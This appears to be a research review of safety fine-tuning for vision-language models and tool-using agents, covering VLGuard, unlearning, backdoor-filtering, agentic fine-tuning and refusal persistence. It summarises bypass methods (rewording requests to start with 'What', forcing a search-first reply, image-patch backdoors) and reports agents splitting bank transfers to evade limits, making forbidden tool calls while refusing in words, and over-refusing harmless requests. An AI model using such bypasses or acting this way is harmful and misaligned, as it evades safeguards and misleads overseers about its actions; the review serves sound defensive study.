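In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the unlearning experiment in both directions on three older VLMs, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. After unlearning on text, fewer than 0.5% of answers to requests written inside images were harmful, according to Llama Guard. After unlearning on images, the number of harmful answers to 72 typed requests on the same harmful subjects fell from 26 to 10 for LLaVA, 23 to 7 for IDEFICS and 11 to 2 for InstructBLIP.

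Safety carried over better from text to images than from images to text. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each one connects images to its language model. For example, InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 tokens, while LLaVA places the image tokens beside the words. This explanation may be right, but three models and 72 requests are too few to establish it.

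The protection from text training was also weaker than the first test suggested. On a more varied set of 90 images with harmful requests written in them, the text-trained models gave harmful answers 16% to 39% of the time. The true rates are probably higher, because human graders found that Llama Guard missed 74% of the unsafe answers after unlearning. The team also makes the stronger claim that most of the removed behavior came back, but they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including gibberish.

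They also trained one component at a time on the image data. Training the language model made responses to typed requests safer. Training the image encoder or the connecting layer had no effect on those responses, which is almost guaranteed because typed requests never pass through those parts.

### What the two kinds of input share

Typed and image prompts both pass through the language model, so changing its weights can affect responses to both. Only images pass through the image encoder and the connecting layer.

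Refusal seems to be partly shared between text and images. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) took the activation directions that accompany refusals of harmful text and added them to Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B as they processed risky image–text prompts that they normally answer. The models' tendency to refuse rose substantially, and by more than on harmless prompts. This fits the evidence from harmless pictures that models can still refuse, but images fail to trigger the refusal. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the refusal direction for text with the shift caused by adding an image. Their average cosine similarity was 0.35, so the two overlap but are far from identical.

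Harmful training on text would probably also produce harm on image prompts, the empty cell in the table, because the fine-tuning would change the shared weights and images already tend to weaken refusals. What the model learned about specific subjects might carry over less well. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) found that VLMs could not detect a concept such as a zebra in pictures when their image–text training had left it out, even though the separate vision and language models could each handle it. It would take few resources to test transfer from text to images directly by training Gemma3-4B on the same prejudiced questions and answers, with a written description in place of each photograph, and running both sets of test prompts.

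Safety tests need to cover both text and images, because neither is reliably the harder test. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that LLaVA and VILA models refused harmful prompts less often when part of the content was in an image. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared harmful requests with and without an accompanying image on eight released models. Overall, attacks succeeded about equally often, 31% of the time with images and 35% without. But attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 9% of the time with images and 30% without, while attacks on Qwen VL Plus succeeded 47% of the time with images and 31% without. A developer who fine-tunes a VLM needs to test it before and after training with typed requests, requests written inside images, and image-text pairs in which only the picture shows the danger.

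## How can a vision-language model be fine-tuned without losing safety?

A developer can make a VLM refuse most harmful requests by adding a few thousand safety examples with images to its training data. Whether it still answers harmless questions depends mostly on what else is in that data. Published over-refusal rates after such training range from a few percent to more than 90%, though they come from different tests. Keeping a VLM safe while a customer trains it for their own task is a separate problem, and researchers have barely tested methods for it.

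### VLGuard

Most of this work starts from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, in which Zong, Bohdal and colleagues built VLGuard, the first public safety dataset that pairs images with text. They first measured how much safety visual instruction tuning had removed by sending the same text-only requests to VLMs and to the chat models those VLMs were built on. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 26.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions, while Vicuna, its chat model, answered 9.5%. LLaVA also answered more of the harmless ones (91.2% against 74.0%), so the tuning had made it more willing to answer in general.

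Part of the cause was harmful training data. A safety classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's supposedly ordinary training set, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. The 7B model still answered 22.5% of the unsafe questions when it was retrained without them. The LoRA versions were less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones when trained on the original data, but about equally safe when trained on the cleaned data. The team infers that a model learns harmful behavior from a small number of examples more readily with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

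VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, with text written by GPT-4. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a response that explains the problem. Each safe image comes with a harmless question and its answer, and with a harmful question and a refusal. A developer can use the resulting set of about 3,000 pairs in two ways. Mixed fine-tuning adds the pairs to the data for visual instruction tuning, where they made up only 0.3% of the total for LLaVA. Post-hoc fine-tuning trains an already trained VLM on the pairs and 5,000 harmless examples from its original training data, which took less than an hour on two GPUs.

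The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent.

| Test | Before | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests written inside an image (FigStep) | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answers harmful questions about safe images | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answers instructions about harmful images | 72.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Answers typed harmful requests with a jailbreak suffix | 78.3 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
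| Answers harmless XSTest questions | 91.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Beats GPT-4's answer to harmless image questions | 18.8 | 19.0 | 20.8 |

Human evaluators had no consistent preference between the old and new models' answers to harmless questions, though they compared only 30 per model. The protection also extended to subjects outside the training data, as a model trained without any privacy examples still refused every harmful privacy image. Text-only safety examples left the FigStep rate at 87.0%.

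These results look almost too good, perhaps partly because the test set was built from the same image collections as the training set, with the same instructions to GPT-4. A model could therefore do well on the test by learning how GPT-4 phrases a harmful question.

### Refusing on the first word

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that this had happened. More than 80% of the harmless questions in VLGuard's training data begin with "What", and only harmful ones begin with "Share", so a model can fit the data by using the first word. To test this, the team reworded harmful questions to start with "What" and harmless ones to start with "Share". The table shows percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's test questions. The last two rows are models that the team trained by unlearning.

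| Training | Harmful, answered | Harmful, reworded | Harmless, refused | Harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| Unlearning, NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning, RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The second column counts an attack as successful if any of three rewordings got a harmful answer. The extra tries explain some of the rise, since the rate for the model without safety training also rose by 26 points. With a single rewording, the VLGuard model answered 24.7% of the harmful questions, while an attack that searches for a string of tokens to break the model succeeded on only 5.5%. Rewordings that did not begin with "What" hardly worked, and when the team hid the word "What" from the model, its probability of refusing rose sharply. This is strong evidence that the model's refusals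 depend on the first word, at least in the two sizes of LLaVA that the team tested.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is a form of unlearning that never shows the model a refusal to copy, so the first word has nothing to become associated with. Their first method, RMU, minimizes

‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the model's activations at one layer for a harmful example x, v is a fixed random vector and c sets its size. The model ends up with a meaningless internal representation of harmful inputs. The other method, NPO, minimizes an expression equivalent to

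(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the current model gives the example, p₀ is the original model's probability and β controls the shape of the curve. The loss approaches zero as p falls far below p₀, so training stops pushing once the model has moved away from the example. Both methods also train on harmless data to preserve ability, and accuracy on ordinary image questions fell by only 1 or 2 points.

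However, the unlearned models often give irrelevant answers instead of refusing. After RMU, 94.0% of responses to harmful questions were irrelevant and only 4.8% were refusals. After NPO, the two were about equally common. The team's judge counts irrelevant answers as safe, which is fair as a measure of harm. But a user who asks about a dangerous drug combination is better off with a refusal that explains the danger than with an unrelated paragraph.

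### How much over-refusal?

In the VLGuard study, LLaVA answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on VLGuard alone. Its average score on general image tests barely changed (61.4 before, 61.6 after), so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the drop. Adding 5,000 harmless examples to the training data brought the rate back to about 81%, even when those examples were text only.

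Safety training can also reduce a model's general ability. Before VLGuard, *MLLM-Protector* (2024) reported that safety training on about 60,000 image–text pairs severely damaged LLaVA-7B. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), an attempted reproduction of one of the post-hoc VLGuard models scored far below the original on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning.

The worst results come from *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning VLM, on VLGuard. The model's refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless image requests that tests for over-refusal, rose from 21% to 95%, and the 4B version's rose from 27% to 98%. The 8B model's average score on five general tests fell from 78.0 to 16.9, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. Its average safety score on jailbreak tests rose only from 89.3 to 97.0 out of 100.

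VLGuard may not damage every model this way. Rong and colleagues don't mention adding harmless data, which Zong's team had found essential. VLGuard's answers also lack the chain of thought that a thinking model writes, and training on short refusals damaged text reasoning models in the same way.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) got a much milder result on the non-thinking Qwen3-VL-8B. They mixed a few hundred refusals with a larger set of harmless requests paired with the model's own answers. The table compares the studies.

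| Study | Safety training | Test | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | VLGuard alone | XSTest | 8.8% | 58.4% |
| Zong and colleagues | VLGuard and 5,000 harmless examples | XSTest | 8.8% | 19.2% |
| Rong and colleagues | VLGuard | MOSSBench | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Refusals and the model's own harmless answers | MOSSBench | 15.3% | 24.7% |

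### Teaching the model to reason about pictures

Better answers in the safety data should also help. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) gave harmless instructions to a Qwen2-VL-7B model tuned on VLGuard. The model refused 17.6% of them as text alone, 32.6% with a related picture and 42.2% with a blank white one, so much of its caution was a reaction to the presence of an image.

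Ding and colleagues then used MSSBench, which pairs each harmless-looking instruction with one picture that makes it safe and another that makes it dangerous. The original Qwen2-VL responded correctly in 99.2% of the safe situations and 5.0% of the dangerous ones. After fine-tuning on VLGuard, the figures were 64.4% and 62.1%. They conclude that the model refuses most images without recognizing the danger. This slightly overstates the result, because the two scores would add up to 100% if the model refused without regard to the situation, and they add up to 126.5%.

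Next, they had a larger VLM rewrite the VLGuard refusals so that each began with an analysis of why the input was unsafe. After fine-tuning on these answers, Qwen2-VL got 91.2% of the safe situations right and recovered nearly all its ability with multiple images. But it got only 23.0% of the dangerous situations right, so the better answers mostly fixed the over-refusal and did not teach the model to spot hidden danger.

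The team attributes this to VLGuard's images being too simple, since the danger is usually plain from a single picture or from the question. In their own dataset, Multi-Image Safety (MIS), the danger comes from how two images relate. For example, pictures of a camera and a bedroom, with a question about using one in the other, can imply secret filming. Language models wrote the requests, an image generator drew the objects, and people and GPT-4o filtered the results. A large InternVL model wrote responses that describe the pictures, reason about the intent and then answer safely.

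MIS has 4,000 training examples and 2,185 test examples. Two open models, Mantis and MiniCPM-V, gave unsafe answers to about nine in ten test questions. Training InternVL2.5-8B on MIS with 500 general examples greatly reduced the attack success rate on several safety tests and raised average accuracy on five general tests by 0.83%. This is a good result with so little harmless data, though two features probably helped. The teacher came from the same model family as the student, so the training text resembled the student's own writing. The training questions also state their dangerous intent in words, unlike the test questions. The safety gain is more impressive because the model had to generalize to harder questions, but it is unclear whether it learned to reason about the pictures themselves.

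SafeGRPO uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. The model labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, then answers. Its reward is

R = F × (0.5 × T + 0.5 × B)

F is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. T is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong, and otherwise 0.5 plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. B is 1 only if the combination label is right and the model also refuses or answers as it should. A model that refuses everything therefore loses reward on every safe example. The 8B thinking model refused 95% of the MOSSBench requests after training on VLGuard, but only 20% after this training, with an average jailbreak safety score of 99.0 and no loss of general ability. The trainer detects refusals crudely, by looking for words such as "sorry", but the low over-refusal on a separate benchmark suggests that this did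 little harm.

Safety data also has to match the form of the model's output. Many VLMs can answer with a point or a box on the image, which a robot or a program can then act on. Shayegani and colleagues asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to answer the same harmful questions in text and by marking a location. On questions that invite a stereotype about the people pictured, the models refused 75.9% of the time on average when asked for text and 16.7% when asked for a location.

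Training Qwen3-VL-8B on safety examples in text form lowered its refusal rate for harmful location requests from 4.9–15.0% to 0–3.0% across three tests. Training it on refusals in location form raised the rate to 69–97% and also improved text refusals, with no loss in pointing accuracy. The harmless examples also had to match the form of the requests. A model trained without any text-form safety data, including the harmless examples, refused 55.0% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench.

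### Noisy images and threatening images

Some methods change the images instead of the answers. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* that slight random noise in a picture makes VLMs less safe and less accurate. Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 1,000 VLGuard examples, 1,000 text safety instructions (half of them paired with unrelated photographs) and 4,467 general examples with detailed answers. They train only the image encoder and add noise to most of the training images.

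The table shows results on clean images. Toxicity is the percentage of answers to prompts known to provoke toxic text that a classifier scored as toxic. Ability is the score on MM-Vet, a general test.

| Model | Toxicity: before | VLGuard | Robust-VLGuard | Ability: before | VLGuard | Robust-VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5 | 27.7 | 29.9 | 59.9 | 42.9 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7 | 50.3 | 43.6 | 33.0 | 28.8 | 30.3 |
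| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8 | 41.3 | 16.0 | 26.7 | 17.5 | 26.9 |

Robust-VLGuard preserved more ability than VLGuard in all three models and was safer in two. After this fine-tuning, noise made little difference to the safety of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Robust-VLGuard differs from VLGuard in several ways, so its longer general answers may have contributed as much as the noise used in training. If the language model has lost its refusals of typed requests, training only the encoder cannot restore them.

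*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* proposes training on threatening pictures without safety labels. GPT-4o-mini turned abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, such as dark laboratories with warning signs, and an image generator produced 700 pictures from these descriptions. The training data consists of 4,200 neutral questions about the pictures, such as "What does this image show?", with factual answers. The hypothesis is that seeing many threatening scenes makes a model more vigilant, the reverse of emergent misalignment.

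Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the threatening pictures cut its average attack success rate across three jailbreak tests from 38.8% to 14.2%, almost the same as training on VLGuard (14.4%). The model then refused 2.6% of harmless questions, compared with 9.0% after VLGuard. VLGuard worked better when the image showed the harmful content, and the threatening pictures worked better on the third test. The other three models showed the same pattern. Training on the pictures also strengthened an internal feature. Adding this feature to the original model made it safer, and removing it from the trained model made it less safe.

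This result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Every training example answers the user's question, and other studies have found that such data weakens refusals. The team compared the pictures with text-only safety data and with a mixture of the two, but cheerful pictures with the same neutral questions would be a more informative control. The effect was also weaker when models stronger than GPT-4o-mini wrote the scene descriptions.

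### Keeping safety while training for another task

All these methods add safety to a model. There is far less evidence on how to preserve a VLM's existing safety when a customer fine-tunes it.

The closest evidence that VLGuard can keep a model safe during fine-tuning comes from mixed fine-tuning, in which the model learned a new skill and safety together. Safety data making up 0.3% of the training set was enough. But the new skill was general question answering about images, and none of these studies trained a safety-tuned VLM on a customer's narrow task and then measured its refusals again. Lee and colleagues found that safety tuning and visual training pull the weights in different directions, so doing both can give a poor compromise. Merging the weights of separately trained models balanced safety and ability better. *The Forgotten Shield*, a 2026 paper on safety grafting for medical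 VLMs, also changes the weights directly.

A provider can also clean the customer's data. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter called Believe Your Eyes (BYE) to defend against backdoors. In this kind of attack, some training images carry a small patch, and the model learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains that patch.

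1. The provider fine-tunes the model on all of the customer's data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each example, the filter records how the model spreads its attention over the parts of the image as it begins its answer.
3. It computes the entropy of that spread, H = −Σ a_t log a_t, where a_t is the share of attention on image part t. Attention spread evenly over LLaVA's 576 image parts gives H = 6.4, and attention concentrated evenly on four parts gives 1.4.
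4. It keeps the layers where the entropies form two separate groups, averages over those layers, and removes the examples in the low-entropy group.
5. The provider trains the model again from the remaining data.

Rong and colleagues report attack success rates near zero with normal performance on the customer's task. Their method needs no clean reference data, but it requires training twice. Its more important limitation is that it detects a patch that captures the model's attention, so it would not detect harmful answers attached to ordinary photographs. It also would not detect the gradual loss of refusals from harmless data, which is the problem most customers face.

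## Does training a model to use tools make it less cautious?

Training a model on ordinary tool use usually makes it more likely to carry out harmful tasks, even when the data contain nothing harmful. Part of the increase comes from new skill, because an agent that has learned to use a website can also misuse one. The main evidence against this comes from a study of carelessness with legitimate requests, in which 84% of the gain from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness. Refusals learned in conversation carry over only partly to tool calls, so developers need to include tool calls in safety training and testing.

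### Ordinary web and coding data

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train three open models on benign web browsing data and, separately, on benign coding data. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the coding data.

The researchers tested the web agents on 165 everyday tasks on realistic websites and on 63 harmful tasks from their own benchmark, WebDojo. They tested the coding agents on 124 household puzzles, to be solved by writing code in a simulated home, and on the harmful tasks in the RedCode-Exec benchmark. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

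| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed (ASR) | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| Web: GLM-4-9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Web: Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Code: Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| Code: GLM-4-9B | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
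| Code: Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| Code: GPT-4o-mini | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Code: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

The attack success rate (ASR) rose in all eight cases, but refusals did not always fall. On the web tasks, GLM-4 refused two harmful tasks before training and three after. Qwen's refusals rose from two to eight, yet its ASR quadrupled. Before training, both models mostly failed at harmful tasks without refusing them, just as they failed at ordinary ones, so their higher ASR comes mainly from greater skill.

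Llama's web results are better evidence of lost caution, since its refusals fell from 20 tasks to 5. But it completed 39 harmful tasks, up from 15, so some of the new successes must be tasks it had previously tried and failed. The coding results for Llama and Gemini also point to lost caution. Llama completed no more puzzles than before, but its ASR rose by 23 points and its refusals almost disappeared. GPT-4o-mini refused nearly as often as before, but its ASR still rose by 12 points.

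Greater skill is a less likely explanation when nobody asks the model for anything harmful. In the staged leak tests of *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, training on benign tool-use records raised the leak rate from 4.6% to 15.5%. After training on adversarial tool-use records, the rate was about 24%, and it was about the same when those records were filtered to leave only benign ones.

### Choosing how the reply begins

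Hahm and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to a change in the first words of the reply, as work on shallow safety alignment did for chat models. All of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of those on the coding tasks began with "I can't". After fine-tuning, the model gave high probability to opening words that start the task.

If the opening decides the outcome, changing it should bring refusals back. When the team made every reply begin with "I can't", the Llama web agent refused all the harmful tasks. Its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%, however, and the coding agent's fell from 84.3% to 46.8%. The coding agent also still completed 48.1% of the harmful tasks, down from 63.4%. (Before this change, the fine-tuned web agent had an ASR of 76.2%, against 61.9% in the table above, so figures for what seems to be the same agent can differ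 by 14 points.)

Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening:

1. A strong language model such as GPT-4o writes five candidate openings.
2. The agent tries each one on a few ordinary and harmful tasks. The score is the share of ordinary tasks it completes plus the share of harmful tasks it refuses.
3. If the best score passes a threshold, the language model sees the best openings so far when it writes the next five.
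4. After 20 rounds, the opening with the highest score goes in front of every reply.

PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points for the web agents and 44.6 points for the coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points in both areas. The gain in refusals is worth that loss, but PING worked less well for some agents. The Llama coding agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks with PING, though the rate was just 12.2% with WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests, used alone. For Gemini, the rate was 69.5% with PING, 26.9% with WildGuard, and 80.8% with both.

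The position of the text matters too. With optimized text at the start of its reply, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks, compared with 14.3% when optimized text came at the end of the user's request. A linear probe gives a likely reason. In the fine-tuned agent, the probe's signal was still strong on words such as "hacking tools" in the request but low at the last token before the reply. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at that token raised refusals from 0% to 95.9%, though it also caused over-refusal. The agent still detects harm but doesn't act on it, much like chat models after benign fine-tuning. PING doesn't change the weights, so it works only while the operator controls how the reply begins.

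### When the search comes before the refusal

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can lose its caution if caution lowers its reward. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 chat models and a small Llama model to answer factual questions with a search tool in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They used GRPO and PPO, an older RL method. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format.

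Without any attack, the trained models refused harmful requests about as well as the originals. The two versions had refusal scores of 92.5 and 91.8 out of 100 for Qwen, and 97.1 and 96.2 for Llama. The trained Qwen model often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of money laundering. The trained Llama model was already less careful, writing harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search.

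The models' caution depended on refusing before they searched. A short instruction that made them open their reply with a search call got around it. The trained models then wrote queries close to the harmful request, read the results and searched for the next step. In one example, the original Qwen model made one safe search and stopped, while the trained model made three harmful ones, each about a different stage of money laundering. Safety scores fell by up to 69.6% for search queries, 31.8% for answers and 23.8% for refusals.

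These figures probably overstate the effect of the training, because the instruction to search first also made the original models less safe. In a related test, apparently with the same instruction, the original Qwen model scored only 36.1 out of 100 for the safety of its queries and the original Llama model 27.6, so training could have lowered those scores by at most that much.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between two goals. A query that closely repeats the question tends to find the answer, so the reward favors it, whereas safety training had taught the model to refuse or rephrase. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while the safety of the queries fell. GRPO did more damage than PPO, perhaps because it gives every token of a successful attempt the same credit.

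They also found a direction in the activations that separates harmful queries from harmless ones. Training moved the models about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end of this direction. In Qwen, it was nearly unrelated to the ordinary refusal direction, and strengthening the refusal direction changed the wording of refusals but not the queries. Caution in refusing and caution in writing queries therefore seem to be partly separate inside the model.

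Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r = r_task − λ × max(0, h · d)

Here r_task is the reward for a correct answer, h is the activation at the start of a search query in a frozen copy of the original model, d is the harmful-query direction and λ sets the strength. Both h and d have length 1. Training with this reward returned the safety scores to the level of the original models with little loss of accuracy. The training needed only harmless questions, because about a tenth of the ordinary queries fell slightly on the harmful side of the direction. A random direction had no effect. The team tested the repaired models only with the instruction it had used to find the problem, and matching the original models under that instruction is a low standard.

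### Rewarding safe searches

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of having a search tool from the effect of training to use it. It tested Qwen2.5-7B without search, with search, and after RL that rewarded only correct answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, one of them the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), and the share of correct answers to trivia questions.

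| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Correct, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Search tool, no training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Search tool, trained with PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| Search tool, trained with GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 54.7% |
| Trained with PPO and SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 54.9% |

Most of the harm came from giving the agent the tool. PPO training added a little more, while GRPO training made the agent safer than it had been before training, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found. The studies differ in that Zhan and colleagues added a term to stabilize GRPO and did not force the agent to search first. So RL for search does not always reduce caution in normal use. It did more harm to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, whose rate on StrongREJECT rose from 52.7% to 63.5% after PPO.

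SafeSearch trains on ordinary questions and harmful requests together. Ordinary questions earn a reward for correct answers. For harmful requests, the reward is

r = λ_s × [F + λ_q × Σ_t η^(t−1) × v(q_t)]

F scores the final answer. It is negative if the answer is unsafe and otherwise ranges from 1 to 4 depending on its helpfulness, so a refusal that offers safe information scores higher than a bare one. The value v(q_t) is positive if the t-th search query is safe and negative, with a larger magnitude, if it is unsafe. η makes later queries count for less, and the two λ values set the weights. Because the reward scores each query, the model is penalized for an unsafe search even if its answer is harmless.

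The query term improved safety. Without it, the share of harmful answers was 8.9% on RRB and 5.8% on StrongREJECT. Simpler fixes helped much less. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the PPO-trained agent's RRB rate only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents from the results lowered it to 31.7%.

These gains are very large and didn't reduce accuracy, but they have some limits. After SafeSearch, the 3B model still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of one set of jailbreak requests. The model gpt-oss-20b seems to have graded both training and tests, which probably makes the results look better than they are. The agent also searched on only 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, down from 68.6%, so it learned partly to avoid searching. The ordinary questions were trivia, so the study didn't test whether the agent also avoids legitimate searches on sensitive subjects.

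### A study where safety lasted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies a different kind of failure using ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out carelessly. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without specifying the new amount. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order.

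This carelessness existed before any further training. Plaut tested 19 versions of open models, and all of them tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. One of the two graders gave them safety scores between 1.2 and 1.8 out of 3, and gave a score of 2.6 to GPT-5. The open models' developers had already given them safety training, but it had not taught them to take care with tools.

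Since the models were not very safe to begin with, Plaut first trained four of them for safety and then for helpfulness. He used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. He trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, and always graded the tests with a different model from the one that had graded the training data. After the safety training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the new metformin dose.

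The share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S_safe is the safety score after safety training only, S_help is the score after helpfulness training only, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 0 means that the helpfulness training erased the gain, and 1 means that it did no damage. The average was 0.84 at both training strengths, with values for single models between 0.64 and 1.05. In the reverse order, later safety training wiped out almost all of the gain in helpfulness.

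Plaut also compared how much each form of training changed a model's safety and helpfulness scores. The two changes were negatively correlated (R² = 0.77), and training on both goals at once gave a result on the same trend line. The goals aren't incompatible, since GPT-5.1, whose outputs were among the training examples, scored 2.6 for helpfulness and 2.5 for safety. The combined training may have done no better because it had far fewer usable pairs.

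The 84% figure may be largely due to how Plaut built the helpfulness data. He kept only pairs whose helpfulness scores differed by at least 2. An agent that completes a task carelessly usually scores 3, and one that asks the user to choose between clear options usually scores 2. The data would therefore rarely have included pairs that favored acting at once over asking first, so the later training would have done little to discourage asking. Plaut says he has not ruled out a related possibility, that the helpfulness training was ineffective in general.

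### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different kinds of safety. Hahm et al., Yang et al. and Zhan et al. measured how agents respond to harmful requests, where the safe response is usually to refuse. Plaut mostly measured care with legitimate requests, where refusing can be unhelpful or dangerous. For example, ToolEmu includes a request to send firefighters to a burning building. Plaut's models show that a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at handling legitimate ones carefully, or the reverse.

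The studies also started with models that had different safety training. The chat models' refusals came from their developers' training, while Plaut had just trained his models for safety on the kind of task he then tested. Safety training on the tested behavior may last longer than safety training that has to carry over from chat.

Training methods also differ in how they affect caution. Records of successful tasks show only agents that go ahead, and rewards for correct answers favor direct searches. Plaut's helpfulness training, which compared two outputs, mostly preserved the habit of asking first. The training also kept each model close to its previous version, but Plaut doubts that this limit explains why the habit persisted, because the safety training had the same limit and still changed the models a lot.

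Plaut calls his work a new axis of analysis, not a contradiction, which seems right. His result gives developers little reason to expect refusals to survive ordinary agent training. But it does suggest that they can train an agent to be careful and then make it more helpful without losing that care, at least when the helpfulness data don't reward haste. He tested this with one benchmark and one training method, on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

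### Refusing in words while acting

Even before any further training, a model that refuses harmful chat requests may not refuse harmful agent tasks. *AgentAlign* reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused about 90% or more of the typed requests in AdvBench, but only 18.2% and 9.1% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm. The two benchmarks contain different requests, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that tools caused the lower refusal rates.

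A cleaner test gives a model the same request with and without tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the same rules for a simulated bank, including a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting transfers to get around it. In text alone, Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. It sometimes sent $2,000 as two transfers of $1,000. Mistral 7B ranged from 0% to 76% with the tool. It had already given rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of the text-only cases, although the abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. Refusing in text is an easier test, though, because a model that can't make a transfer has less reason to try.

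A model can even do both at once, refusing in its written reply and making the forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this in six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces such as a hospital research office and a bank. They counted a run if two things were true:

- the model called a tool that the rules forbade for that request;
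- its final message refused the request and revealed no personal data.

Under a system prompt that stressed safety, this still happened in all six models, 219 times in total, or about 5% of the roughly 4,500 runs with harmful requests. Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The final message comes after the tool calls, so a model that opened a file, saw private records and then declined to share them would count. Refusing only after the call is a lapse when the tool just reads data, but it would be too late to prevent the harm if the tool had already sent money.

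Rewording the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the most stable model and 57 in the least stable. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks but did not make the models attempt fewer such calls.

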